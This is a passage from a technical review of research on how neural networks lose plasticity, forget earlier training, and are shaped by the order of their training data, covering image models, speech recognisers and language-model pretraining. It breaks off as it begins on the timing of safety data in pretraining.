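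A method that raises the rank of a network's features may also create frozen units. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that training for more diverse features can push units into ranges where their gradient vanishes for most inputs.

### Sharper curvature

A network can struggle with a new task if the loss is very sharply curved at its current weights, because large steps become unstable. Lyle and colleagues tested whether any move away from carefully chosen starting weights would cause this. They compared a network trained on a changing task with one whose weights moved in random directions by steps of the same size. Gradient descent produced sharper curvature than the random steps did. It also produced more interference, meaning that reducing the loss on one example raised it on others. Distance from the starting weights alone therefore did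 not explain the change.

They also found that none of weight size, feature rank or dead units could explain every loss of plasticity on its own. Of the remedies they tried, those thought to smooth the loss landscape, such as layer normalisation, helped most.

Lewandowski, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity*, proposed nearly the opposite. In their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, plasticity fell as the loss became flat in more directions. Both accounts could apply to the same network. If the loss is very steep in a few directions and flat in the rest, steps small enough for the steep directions make little progress in the flat ones.

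Large targets can produce a similar imbalance. Lyle and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict random numbers with a constant added, then trained them on new random numbers. The larger the constant, the worse the networks learned the second set, even though the first task had stayed the same throughout training. One direction in the networks' features had come to represent the constant, and it was much larger than the others. This may partly explain why networks become worse at learning during reinforcement learning, where value estimates tend to move away from zero as an agent improves.

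The 2024 paper concludes that plasticity loss has several independent causes, so fixing one can leave the others in place. Combining layer normalisation with weight decay almost eliminated plasticity loss in a range of artificial tests.

### Tests on language models

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) tested whether language models lose plasticity too. It used eight models with between 5 million and 314 million weights, not counting the tables that represent individual tokens (pieces of text). Each model trained on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then repeated the cycle. After each cycle, a copy of the model trained on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and was scored by its average loss during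 that training.

All eight models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest got worse immediately after the first cycle, while a model with 83 million weights improved until the seventh. The largest improved by more than 1.5% before it began to decline. The researchers fitted the start of the decline with

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{0.8269}$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $T$ the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts a start at about 1.8 trillion tokens, but this is an extrapolation to three times the size of the largest model they tested.

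The researchers kept the learning rate constant after a short warm-up and reset Adam's running averages for each language, so neither a falling learning rate nor outdated averages caused the decline. Three small models trained on a steady mixture of all eight languages also declined, so an abrupt change of language was not necessary. Abrupt changes do seem to worsen the decline, however. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) reports less plasticity loss when tasks change gradually.

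These scores compare each model with its own performance after one cycle, so they don't show that long training made the models worse at learning than newly initialised ones. A model that has declined by this measure may still learn Vietnamese faster than a new one.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that none of the proposed causes they measured tracked the decline in learning in every model. In the 106-million-weight model, the average weight shrank between the eighth and twentieth cycles while learning got worse. In the 53-million-weight model, weights grew during the first seven cycles while learning improved. Dormant units accumulated in both models, mostly in a single layer, but they stopped increasing after the fifth cycle in the 12-million-weight model, where learning declined more than in the other two. Some *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier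 tokens to use, became fixed on very few tokens, and others spread their attention almost evenly, but neither change consistently matched the decline.

Of the four causes, the shrinking effective learning rate has the best support in recent work, because researchers changed it directly and accuracy recovered. Inactive units remain a good explanation for many small ReLU networks. Low rank is hard to defend as an independent cause. Curvature still has support, but it may be a common result of the other changes. *FIRE* (2026) proves that keeping one property of the weight matrices low limits curvature and dormant units and preserves effective rank.

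### Primacy bias as a failure to leave the lazy regime

Most of this work concerns a network's ability to fit new data. *What Can Grokking Teach Us* offers an explanation for the other problem, in which a network fits the new data but generalises poorly. In *grokking*, a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly generalises. A common explanation is that the network first fits the examples in the lazy regime, using its random initial features, and only later replaces those features with better ones.

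The paper proposes that primacy bias occurs when the same process stalls. Training on early data gives the network features that suit those data. If its updates are then too small relative to its weights, the network fits new data by recombining the old features instead of replacing them.

To test the role of step size, the researchers trained a small transformer on addition modulo 117, showing it a fifth of the possible sums. They first used a learning rate too low for grokking. Even after several hundred thousand steps at that rate, raising it to 0.01 changed the features and produced grokking, while raising it to 0.001 did neither. But in one version of the network with layer normalisation, large steps led to good generalisation only after the researchers also reduced the scale of the signals entering the attention heads.

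The account is still a conjecture when applied to primacy bias. In the arithmetic experiment the network replaces random features, and in the warm-start experiment it replaces features learned from a sample of the same data. Those learned features may be easier to improve on than features learned from blurred pictures.

Nguyen and colleagues rely on this account when they attribute slow learning on hard problems to the lazy regime. They add a measure of how well a network's existing features suit a new task. In their digit experiment, more skewed pretraining produced features that suited the rare digits less well, and the network took longer to learn those digits. This fits the theory, since a lazy network learns quickly only what its current features represent well. However, they tried to escape the lazy regime by training for longer. Since the account attributes that regime to small steps,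 raising the learning rate would have been a more direct test.

### Whether the condition is permanent

Dohare and colleagues write that standard networks lose their diversity "gradually and irreversibly". They observed this under ordinary gradient descent, and small changes to the training method prevented it. By Lyle and colleagues' definition, a network has lost plasticity when it cannot optimise as well as a random network, and they point out that a network could enter this state and later escape.

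Several remedies work by keeping the weights in a range where learning is easy. Layer normalisation rescales the input to each unit, which protects units from dying but lets growing weights reduce the effective learning rate. Weight decay counteracts that growth, which may be why the two work well together. Weight growth may also help explain why Dohare and colleagues found that a different form of normalisation made plasticity loss worse in the long run.

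*SingularClip* (2026) lists among the remedies a variant of weight decay that pulls weights towards their initial values instead of zero, by adding $\lambda\lVert\theta - \theta_0\rVert^2$ to the loss. Such penalties can also hold back useful learning. In the walking task, a penalty on large weights that was strong enough to prevent the collapse left the robot with a mediocre gait. Adding continual backpropagation allowed a penalty ten times weaker.

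These methods act throughout training, so their success shows that networks can avoid losing plasticity, but not that a damaged network can recover. Treatments applied afterwards, such as resetting dormant units in an agent or raising the learning rate, are better evidence for recovery. Pawlak, too, found that raising the learning rate closed the warm-start gap.

A higher learning rate doesn't always work. Dohare and colleagues reset their ResNet-18 to a high rate at each of its 20 stages, and it still fell behind. Damage may accumulate over many changes of data even if the damage from one is easy to repair, and Pawlak's networks went through only one. Growing weights could also have made the high rate less effective in the later stages, since *What Can Grokking Teach Us* reports the full benefit of a raised rate only when the weights can't grow.

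### Stiffness and early content

Loss of plasticity is a general decline in a network's ability to learn, and it does not indicate which content the network learned first. A probe that trains the network on random targets measures how easily it can learn something arbitrary. Two networks could get the same score even if one had kept its earliest learned behaviors and the other had lost them all.

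Stiffness also does not favour early content over recent content. When the effective learning rate falls, the network becomes slow to change anything it has learned, including what it learned just before the fall. In the lazy-regime account, old features survive, but these are whatever features the network has when its steps become too small to change them. If the network replaced one set of features with another while its steps were still large, the second set would persist.

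The CIFAR-100 test gives some direct evidence that a network can become worse at learning overall without favouring what it learned first. The first five categories were in the training data for 4,000 epochs and the last five for only 200, yet Dohare and colleagues found no correlation between when a category was added and how accurately the network recognised it.

A network that has lost plasticity can also forget what it learned. The walking robot lost the ability to walk well and then could not relearn it. Dohare and colleagues attribute this to a combination of forgetting and lost plasticity.

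The timing also differs from that of a critical period. In the ImageNet sequence and the larger language models, early training made later learning easier at first, and the harm built up with the total amount of training. These experiments are evidence of impaired later learning, but they don't show that early data do more damage than the same data would do later. To test whether networks hold on to what they learn first more strongly, researchers could teach a network two equally strong behaviors, one after the other, then train against both and compare how quickly each disappears, since a general difficulty in learning would slow the loss of both.

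## What is forgotten and what survives when training moves on

Catastrophic forgetting is the most obvious evidence against the idea that early learning binds a network. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, trained a small network to tell two handwritten digits apart, then trained it on a different pair using the same two outputs. In one run, the network learned the second pair in only tens of steps, while its accuracy on the first fell from 99% to about 16%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the network's new rule gave mostly wrong answers for the old digits.

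How much a network forgets depends largely on whether the new training contradicts the old. When Kwapong gave each pair its own two outputs and trained only those of the current pair, accuracy on the first pair fell by an average of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 35.0 when the pairs shared outputs. Linear models behave similarly. They lose a learned mode quickly when new data contradict it but keep it when the new data never involve it. An account of entrenchment therefore has to specify what survives and under which kinds of later training.

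Kwapong also trained networks on the same two tasks in both orders. Loss on task A was higher when A came first, and the difference almost exactly matched the amount the network had forgotten. He calls this result "close to true by construction", because a network that learns A last finishes near its best performance on A. But the match also requires that learning B first does not make A harder to learn, which was true in these small networks. In some cases, learning B first helped slightly.

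Task order can affect forgetting without favouring the first task. Bell and Lawrence (2022), in *The Effect of Task Ordering in Continual Learning*, trained networks to classify striped patterns in three tasks. Swapping the second and third tasks changed average forgetting by 11 percentage points. In longer sequences, networks forgot less when successive tasks were very different than when they were similar. The best order may depend on the amount of data. For one class of simple loss functions, the bounds in *Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, 2026) favour keeping similar tasks apart when each task has plenty of data, and placing them together when each has little.

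### Which examples a network forgets

Networks forget some examples much more readily than others. Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2024), in *Forgetting Order of Continual Learning*, split the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 into two tasks of 50. They trained ten networks for 100 epochs on the first task and then for 100 on the second, and recorded after every epoch which pictures from the first task each network classified correctly. A picture's *learning speed* is the share of the first task's epochs after which the network got it right:

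$$\text{speed}(x,y) = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} \mathbb{1}\left[f^{e}(x) = y\right]$$

Here $f^e$ is the network after epoch $e$, and the bracket counts as 1 if the network assigns picture $x$ to the correct category $y$. With 100 epochs, a picture the network gets right from epoch 11 onwards scores 0.9, and one it gets right only from epoch 81 onwards scores 0.2.

The researchers counted a picture as remembered if the network classified it correctly at the end of both tasks. Networks were much more likely to remember pictures they had learned quickly. When the researchers grouped the test pictures by how many of the ten networks remembered them, that number had a correlation of 0.995 with the group's average learning speed. The pattern persisted when the networks also practised on stored pictures from the first task. With more stored pictures, the networks still remembered most of the same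 pictures, along with others they had learned more slowly.

The correlation of 0.995 overstates how well learning speed predicts forgetting. With ten networks there can be at most eleven groups, so the correlation describes a trend in group averages, not in individual pictures. Part of it also follows from the definitions. A picture the network never learns has a speed near zero and can't count as remembered, because the network gets it wrong at the end of the first task. But the definitions don't explain the whole pattern, since the epoch-by-epoch records show networks getting slowly learned pictures wrong as soon as the task changes.

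Learning speed also combines how soon the network first gets a picture right with how reliably it does so afterwards. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting During Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) had measured the two separately during ordinary training on a single task. They defined a *forgetting event* as a change from a correct to an incorrect answer on the same training example. They called an example *unforgettable* if the network learned it and never got it wrong again. On MNIST, 91.7% of digits were unforgettable in all five runs, compared with only 31.3% of pictures on CIFAR-10.

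The later in training the networks first got an example right, the more forgetting events it tended to have, but the rank correlation was only 0.56. That correlation is probably a better guide than 0.995 to the link between early learning and stability, although it measures forgetting within one task, not after a change of task.

In Kwapong's paper, "learning order" means the order in which a network trains on whole tasks. The paper does not compare examples within a task, so despite its title, it does not test either result.

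### Easiness as a common cause

In both sets of experiments, all the pictures for a task were available from its first epoch. The "early-learned" pictures were therefore easier to learn rather than shown sooner. Hacohen and Tuytelaars treat learning speed as a stand-in for simplicity. If easy pictures are both quick to learn and hard to forget, early learning will be correlated with retention even if learning something early does nothing to protect it.

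Toneva and colleagues provide some evidence for this explanation. The unforgettable pictures they show are typical members of their category, such as a plane against a clear sky, while the most forgotten ones are unusual or ambiguous. They also assigned random labels to 20% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. None of the mislabelled pictures was unforgettable, and networks forgot them far more often than the same pictures with their original labels. The relabelling changed how well the pictures agreed with the rest of the data, but not the pictures themselves or the time they spent in the training set.

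In another experiment, the researchers took 5,000 pictures that a network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, then trained on the two groups alternately for 20 epochs at a time. Training only on the forgettable pictures caused very little forgetting of the others, while training only on the unforgettable ones caused a lot, more than when the researchers divided the pictures at random. They suggest that the forgettable pictures may "support" the unforgettable ones. For example, learning to recognise an odd-looking truck can help with ordinary trucks because it still has wheels and a cab, but ordinary trucks teach the network little about the odd one's unusual features.

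On this account, the easy pictures survive because later training continues to reinforce what the network learned from them, so their survival does not count as persistence of early learning.

Support is unlikely to be the only reason. Hacohen and Tuytelaars varied the second task, having the network learn different categories, identify how pictures had been rotated, or learn random labels. Much the same selection of stored pictures worked best for preserving the first task in each case, even though random labels should do little to reinforce the concept of a truck. Easy pictures may also survive because the network scores the correct category far above the others, so it takes a larger disturbance to the weights to change the answer.

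To separate the effect of learning an example early from the effect of its being easy, researchers would have to control when a network sees each example. Psychologists studying how people read had already done this with much smaller networks.

### Words learned early and words learned late

People recognise and say words they learned early in life faster than words they learned later, which psychologists call the *age-of-acquisition effect*. The effect is hard to interpret because early words also tend to be more common. Ellis and Lambon Ralph (2000), in *Age of acquisition effects in adult lexical processing reflect loss of plasticity*, found the same effect in neural networks. They trained the networks on some patterns from the start and added others later, while continuing to train on the early ones. The networks ended up handling the early patterns better than the late ones.

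Ellis and Lambon Ralph attribute the difference to a gradual loss of plasticity, which left the networks less able to tell the late patterns apart. Zevin and Seidenberg (2002), in *Age of Acquisition Effects in Word Reading and Other Tasks*, explain how this can happen. The units in such networks have an S-shaped response, with an output $a$ between 0 and 1. The gradient that passes through a unit includes the factor

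$$a(1-a)$$

which is 0.25 when $a = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 when $a = 0.99$. Early training pushes outputs towards 0 or 1, so the same error later produces a much smaller change in the weights. ReLU units don't have this problem, although they can die.

In Ellis and Lambon Ralph's networks, the early patterns kept their advantage even when the late patterns had far more practice in total. But the patterns were strings of random bits, and the correct output was the input with 10% of its bits changed at random, so learning one pattern gave a network almost no help with the next. English spelling is different, because someone who can read "mist" already knows most of what they need to read "fist".

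Zevin and Seidenberg tested whether this matters by training networks to convert the spelling of words into sounds. They presented two groups of words almost exactly the same number of times in total, but concentrated one group's practice early in training and the other's late. In the first simulation, both groups were part of a vocabulary of 2,891 English words. The early words had a small advantage at first, but by the end the average error was 0.50 for both groups. A second simulation used words with unusual spellings, such as "beige" and "phlegm". The networks learned the early words after about 2 epochs and the late words after nearly 7, but they finished with 85% accuracy on both groups.

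The other two simulations used only 68 words. In one, Zevin and Seidenberg divided the words into two lists with almost no overlap in spelling or sound. For example, "cob" and "hog" were on one list, and "bad" and "pan" were on the other. In the other simulation, they rearranged the same words so that both lists contained the same letters and sounds.

| Arrangement of the lists | Presentations needed, early words | Presentations needed, late words | Final error, early words | Final error, late words |
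|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little overlap | 242 | 270 | 0.74 | 1.13 |
| Shared letters and sounds | 262 | 52 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

With little overlap, the early words kept an advantage even though the late words had most of their practice just before the test. Total practice was equal and each list took a turn as the early and the late one, so neither frequency nor easiness can explain the advantage, which is direct evidence that timing can matter. But the effect was modest. Zevin and Seidenberg ran this simulation only twice, and by the end the networks pronounced every word correctly and differed only in how close their outputs were to the targets. The final error on late words was the same in both arrangements, so the lack of overlap seems to have helped the early words without making the late ones worse.

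When the lists shared letters and sounds, the networks needed only about a fifth as many presentations to learn the late words as the early ones, and the advantage of learning a word early disappeared. This doesn't show whether the shared spelling rules themselves would be hard to remove, because both lists used them throughout training.

Early practice didn't make words permanent either. Near the end of the second simulation, when the early words had become rare, the networks began to unlearn them. A few extra presentations were enough to stop the decline.

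Zevin and Seidenberg also argue that the age at which people learn a word is itself affected by how frequent, long and easy to picture the word is. The same objection applies to learning speed in image classifiers. A reply, *The influence of age of acquisition in word reading and other tasks*, reports that age of acquisition still affected how French readers read words aloud when cumulative frequency was controlled. This control rules out one common cause but not every other source of difficulty. Experiments that control the order of learning are more convincing. Mermillod (2012), in *Computational Evidence That Frequency Trajectory Theory Does Not Oppose But Emerges*, cites two kinds of experiment that found an effect in people, one with artificial patterns and one with foreign vocabulary.

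### Traces of a lost language

The age-of-acquisition networks kept training on what they had learned first. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, studied what remains when that training stops completely. They based the study on international adoption. Children who move to a new country young often lose all conscious knowledge of their first language. But as adults, Korean-born adoptees in Sweden and the Netherlands relearn Korean sound contrasts faster than people who never heard the language as children. Researchers usually explain this by a biological critical period.

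Plantinga and colleagues trained speech recognisers, each with 109 million weights, on about 1,000 hours of English, French or German. In each recogniser, a 12-layer encoder processes the sound and a six-layer decoder turns the result into text. After about 8,400 updates, when a model had basic proficiency in its first language, they switched all the training data to a second language. They kept all the weights but replaced the list of word fragments that the model could output. The main example is a model that switched from German to French.

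The learning rate rose over the first 12,000 updates and never fell late in training, so a falling rate can't explain why anything survived. Unusually large steps at the beginning can't explain it either, because the model learned German while the rate was still rising.

To track the loss of German, the researchers connected the changing encoder to the decoder of a German-only model. Within 4,000 updates of the switch, the combination predicted the next word fragment correctly 25.9% of the time. With shuffled input instead of the real recording, the decoder still scored 25.4% by guessing from the preceding text. By this measure, the model had lost virtually all its German. But the test can't show whether the encoder had lost the information about German sounds or now represented it in a form the old decoder couldn't read.

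The early German training didn't impair the model's French. The model reached 80% accuracy in 30% fewer updates than one that started with French, and the two finished at 93.6% and 93.7%. Both had the same total number of updates, so the model that began with German matched the other with less training in French.

### What remained, and where

In one of several tests for traces of German, Plantinga and colleagues froze each network and trained a simple classifier on each layer's output to identify German speech sounds. The classifier did better on the model previously trained on German than on the French-only model, and the advantage was largest in layers 1 to 4. A control model trained on English and then French also had some advantage in these layers, so part of the benefit came from features that English and German share.

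Another test compared how different models organise the same 500 German recordings. For each pair of recordings, it measured how similar a model's two internal responses were, then checked whether another model ranked the pairs in the same order. This allows a comparison of two networks without matching their individual units. In layers 1 to 4, the former German model remained more similar to a German-only model than a French-only model was. This excess similarity levelled off at 8.3% after about 15,000 updates. The other eight layers kept almost no trace of the German training.

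The excess was 6.3% for the control model that had started with English, and the confidence intervals overlapped, so this comparison can't distinguish a trace of German from a more general trace of Germanic languages.

Plantinga and colleagues tested whether early learning had survived French training by then training the models on German. The model that had learned German before French reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than the French-only model. It also needed 12.8% fewer steps than the model that had started with English, so most of the advantage came from having learned German specifically. This faster relearning, known as savings, occurred in a large network trained on real speech, and it is stronger evidence of persistence than anything in the image experiments. Some knowledge specific to German survived the French training even though that training did not reward it.

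To find out which layers were responsible, they swapped groups of layers between the former German model and the French-only one, let the joined parts adjust to each other and repeated the relearning test. The advantage was smallest when they swapped layers 1 to 4. According to the paper's abstract, the advantage disappeared, but according to its main text, the swap only removed a significant fraction of it. This shows that the early layers contributed to faster relearning, but not that they account for all of the advantage.

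### Do higher layers protect the lower ones?

Chang, Monaghan and Welbourne (2019) describe two explanations for the lasting effects of early experience. One is that young systems are more plastic, and the other is that later learning builds on early representations. Plantinga and colleagues favour the second, and propose that low layers resist revision because higher layers depend on them. Changing how a network detects basic sound patterns could disrupt everything it computes from those patterns, whereas changing a high-level category affects little else.

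The location of the traces fits this explanation, but it also fits a simpler one. French and German share many basic sound patterns, so the low layers already partly suited French and needed to change less than the higher layers, which had to handle a different set of words. If changing some of the old low-level features made no difference to the French training loss, training would have left them alone whether or not anything depended on them. Parts of an old solution survive for this reason in the linear models that Lin and colleagues analysed.

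Other results are harder to reconcile with strong protection of early learning. After the switch to French, the organisation of the low layers quickly became almost as similar to that of a French-only model as two French-only models are to each other. Only a small remnant of German survived in these layers.

Once training moved to French, the higher layers that depended on the German features were also of little use, so the low layers could have been protected only if the new French skills depended on them. That dependence would protect the features French uses but not those specific to German, yet the relearning test shows that some German-specific learning survived.

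If higher layers protect the lower ones they depend on, longer training in the first language should leave a stronger trace, because more later learning relies on the lower layers. The trace nearly doubled between 3,400 and 5,000 updates, but it peaked between 5,000 and 6,700 and had begun to decline by 8,400. Three of the four language pairs followed this pattern, while the models that switched from English to French kept gaining from longer initial training. Longer training may also make the lower layers more specialised, so that they need to change more when the language switches. In that case, dependence is not the only factor.

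A more direct test would re-initialise the higher layers and the decoder when the language changes, but keep layers 1 to 4. If the low layers retain traces of German because the higher layers depend on them, those traces should then shrink. If they retain them simply because French training creates little pressure to change the old features, re-initialising the higher layers should make little difference. The new layers would first need some training with the low layers frozen, because gradients passed back through their random weights would otherwise disrupt the low layers.

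Even a clear result would not show that German survived because it came first. Plantinga and colleagues always put the lost language first and never compared this with putting the same amount of German in the middle of French training. A model might relearn German just as quickly after learning it second and then losing it.

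## Language models pretrained on the same material in different orders

The most direct way to test whether it matters when a network learns something is to train several copies of a model on the same text, with one part placed at a different point for each copy, and compare the finished models. Language models suit this test because pretraining usually uses each text only once, so the order of the data determines when the model is trained on it.

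Each order needs a complete pretraining run, so researchers seldom test large models, and most of the evidence comes from small ones. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) used about 2,730 hours on A100 processors to train at 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens. At a billion weights, they had enough computing for only two of their four orders. A model on the scale of Meta's Llama-3-8B, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, would take roughly a thousand times as much computing per run as the 410-million-weight model.

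### Sorting the whole training set

Elgaar and Amiri trained Pythia models, a family built for research, on the same passages from the Pile, a public text collection, in four different orders. One order was random. The other three sorted the passages by the age at which people typically learn their words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of verbs. Everything else, including the learning-rate schedule, stayed the same.

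To identify stages of training, the researchers took 14 measurements of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their size and singular values, and used a statistical model to group the checkpoints into five phases. Models went through the same phases whatever the data order, which mainly changed how long they stayed in each one. This combined analysis covered only the smallest models, with 14 million weights, and the size of the weights probably depends a good deal on the learning-rate schedule, which was the same in all the runs. The analysis suggests that reordering data does not create new stages of training, but two models can still learn different things while passing through the same stages.

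The finished small models differed depending on the training order. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of "wh-" question by about 9 percentage points on average, with the largest gains below 100 million weights and none at 410 million. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most two" by about 14 points. Late in training, the loss of small models trained in random order began to rise again, and their output layers came to rely on a few dominant directions. This largely did not happen in small models trained in the sorted orders. The differences between orders were smaller at 410 million weights.

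Reversing the verb-variety order removed much of its advantage, so the direction of the sorting matters, not just the sorting. This is good evidence of path dependence in small models. It does not show that early passages have special influence, because reversing the order changes both what comes first and what comes last. Sorting also changes the mix of sources at each stage. The frequency order, for example, puts more computer code early, more medical abstracts near the middle and more web pages late.

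### One kind of text before another

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, asked a narrower question: does early training on one kind of data leave a network worse at learning another? They trained one copy of a network on the target data from the start and another on different data first, then gave both the same second phase, made up mostly of target data. *Primacy sensitivity* is the gap in target loss that remains:

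$$\Delta_{\text{prim}}(N) = \lim_{t\to\infty}\left[\ell\big(\theta^{(N)}_{\text{other}}(t)\big) - \ell\big(\theta^{(N)}_{\text{target}}(t)\big)\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of weights, $\ell$ is the loss or error on the target data, and $\theta_{\text{other}}(t)$ and $\theta_{\text{target}}(t)$ are the weights after $t$ steps for the networks that began with the other data and the target data, respectively. A positive value means that starting with the other data did lasting harm. Harwani and Zheng approximated the limit of infinite training by training until performance on the target data levelled off.

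They first tried this on simple networks with two hidden layers that classified handwritten characters or pictures of clothes. The "other" data were real pictures with random labels, which the network had to memorise one by one. After 30,000 updates on these data, the network received 120,000 more, three quarters of them on correctly labelled pictures and the rest on a new set of random labels. Narrow networks that had begun with random labels ended up much less accurate on the target task than equally narrow ones that had begun with correct labels. The gap shrank steeply with width and almost vanished in the widest networks.

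Achille and colleagues found no lasting harm from shuffled category labels, but their network only had to rename whole categories. Memorising a separate label for every picture probably forces larger changes in the lower layers. The learning rate was constant and the two tasks had separate outputs, so neither a falling learning rate nor a conflict in the last layer explains the harm.

By the end, the networks got most of the first set of random labels wrong, so their later learning was impaired even though they had not kept most of what they learned first. Harwani and Zheng also compared the units that responded most strongly at the end of each phase. Narrow networks reused more of the same units, which fits the idea that a wide network can learn the new task with units that the old task barely used. But this is only a correlation across network sizes, and they did not test the idea by changing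 the overlap directly.

Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with about 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. The first half of each model's training text was either English or one of four other types: code, mathematics, German or Finnish. The second half was three quarters English and one quarter the other type. At every size and with every type of text, the models that started on the other type ended with a higher loss on English than those that started on English. Harwani and Zheng call the difference substantial but show it only in a chart, without giving numbers.

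### How much of the gap comes from quantity

The English-first models also saw far more English. From the training schedule, the billion-weight runs divide as follows (calculated here; the last row describes the remedy that Harwani and Zheng propose):

| Training order | English updates | Updates on the other text |
|---|---|---|
| English first | 75,250 | 10,750 |
| Other text first | 32,250 | 53,750 |
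| Other text first, with Exposure Therapy | about 48,400 | about 37,600 |

A model with 2.3 times as much English training should predict English better even if order has no effect. In the formula, this advantage would fade as $t$ grows, but only if the second phase is long enough for the extra training to stop mattering.

That seems unlikely here, because all three models look short of data, which is when extra training helps most. Each update used 16,384 bytes of text, so the largest model, with a billion weights, trained on about 1.4 bytes per weight in total. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per weight, and a token usually covers several bytes. Harwani and Zheng describe their models as short of capacity relative to their data, and they increased the data with model size to keep them so. But the data grew more slowly than the models, and even the smallest model had only about 2.9 bytes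 per weight.

*Exposure Therapy* replaces 30% of all updates, from the first step onwards, with updates on English text from a fixed tenth of the English training set. The total number of updates stays the same, and those texts still appear in ordinary training. The method reduced the English loss of models that began with another type of text, as well as their average loss over both types. Harwani and Zheng conclude that early exposure reserves capacity for later learning.

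The numbers of updates could also explain these results. English loss was lowest for the models with the most English updates, highest for those with the fewest, and in between for Exposure Therapy. Average loss over the two types, each counted equally, was generally lowest when updates were divided most evenly between them and highest when they were divided least evenly.

The amount of practice with the new text may not fully explain the results. In one variation with the smallest models, English came first and the second phase contained only the new text. Exposure Therapy then gave the models more practice with code and mathematics but barely changed how well they learned either. It did help them learn German and Finnish, which have less in common with English, and they forgot less of the English.

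A better-controlled experiment would give every model the same total amount of each text and the same long final phase in English, and would move only the block of other text from the beginning to the middle. A check requiring less compute would be to continue training the models that began with other text for about 57,000 more steps, until they had seen as much English as the English-first models. If the gap closed, it would not be a lasting effect of order.

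Datology AI, a company that prepares training data, found a similar benefit from early mixing. Making 1–5% of the pretraining text chemistry, symbolic music or mathematical proofs gave better results after fine-tuning on that subject than pretraining on general text alone. Mixing general text back in during fine-tuning did not give the same benefit. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* tests persistence more directly. It trained models with 135 million and 1 billion weights in three stages, teaching them a skill in the second and something else in the third. How well a model performed right after learning the skill did not reliably predict how much of it the model would keep. Including some of the skill's data in pretraining made the skill last better. But when a small amount of data is mixed through pretraining, the model sees it spread over a long period and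 trains on the same kind of data again later, so the benefit may not come from seeing it early.

### Learning a second language late

Tests for a second-language critical period control the quantity of training data better. People who start a second language after childhood usually end up less proficient than those who start early. Adults who stop using their first language seldom lose it completely. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, looked for both effects in two language models, GPT-2 (137 million weights) and RoBERTa (125 million weights).

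Each model trained on 600 million tokens of English and 600 million of either German or Finnish, with six passes through each language. Some models alternated between the two languages from the start, while others finished the first language before seeing any of the second. Models that learned English second did as well in English as those that alternated, and often slightly better. With 48 passes through each language instead of six, the results were nearly equal.

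The comparison isn't perfect. The late starters had all their English at the end, when nothing competed with it, which may have offset some harm from starting late. Their optimiser also restarted when they switched to English, and if the learning rate restarted too, that could have removed an impairment, as it did in Pawlak's image classifiers. Still, training on Finnish or German first looked harmful in Harwani and Zheng's study, where the comparison models had more English, and harmless here, where the amounts were equal. This supports the explanation that the apparent harm came from having less English.

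When training switched from English to a second language, the models lost almost everything they had learned of English. Models trained first on German or Finnish lost that language too, even after 48 passes over the data. Continuing to train on the first language alongside the second prevented the loss. These tests measured only what the models could still do, so they would have missed the kind of savings (faster relearning) that Plantinga and colleagues found in speech recognisers.

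Constantinescu and colleagues could produce a critical period by building one in. After the first language, they added a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to it, known as elastic weight consolidation:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{second}}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

The first term is the loss on the second language, $\theta_i^*$ is each weight at the end of the first language, $F_i$ is its Fisher information, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the usual form, up to a constant factor. Models with a strong penalty kept their first language but learned the second badly, while those with a weak penalty learned the second well but lost much of the first. The two human effects appeared together only because the researchers had deliberately reduced the models' plasticity.

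They suggest that older studies, such as Ellis and Lambon Ralph's, found an advantage for early learning because they used tiny networks. That fits Harwani and Zheng's finding that the harm from early data fades as networks get wider. Similarity between the languages had little effect. In another test, with eleven different starting languages, starting with the programming language Java led to better English grammar than starting with most of the human languages.

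In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) repeated the test with recordings of parents talking to young children. They used HuBERT, which learns without transcripts by predicting automatically generated labels for hidden stretches of sound. They trained it on Japanese or French for between 5,000 and 120,000 steps, then on English for 120,000. They then tested whether it could match a syllable such as "dig" to the same syllable from another speaker rather than to "dog". Models that started English later did as well as those that started earlier, or better.

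When English was the first language, models trained on it for longer lost more accuracy in it after training switched to the other language, which is the opposite of the human pattern. Part of the reason may be that they had more accuracy to lose. Models that were switched very early improved at English while training on the other language.

Koga and colleagues did find one sign of impairment. None of the models that began with another language matched a model trained on English alone, even though all had the same number of English training steps. The shortfall was greatest after brief training in the first language, so it does not look like entrenchment that grows with training. It may come from the training method, because the labels for the English recordings came from a model trained only on the other language.

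### When to introduce safety data

If early learning lasted best, developers who want a model to refuse harmful requests should start teaching it to do so at the beginning of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* with models of 1.7 billion weights, each trained on 600 billion tokens. The safety data included examples of refusing harmful requests and harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger. Some versions also used a special marker to flag unsafe passages.

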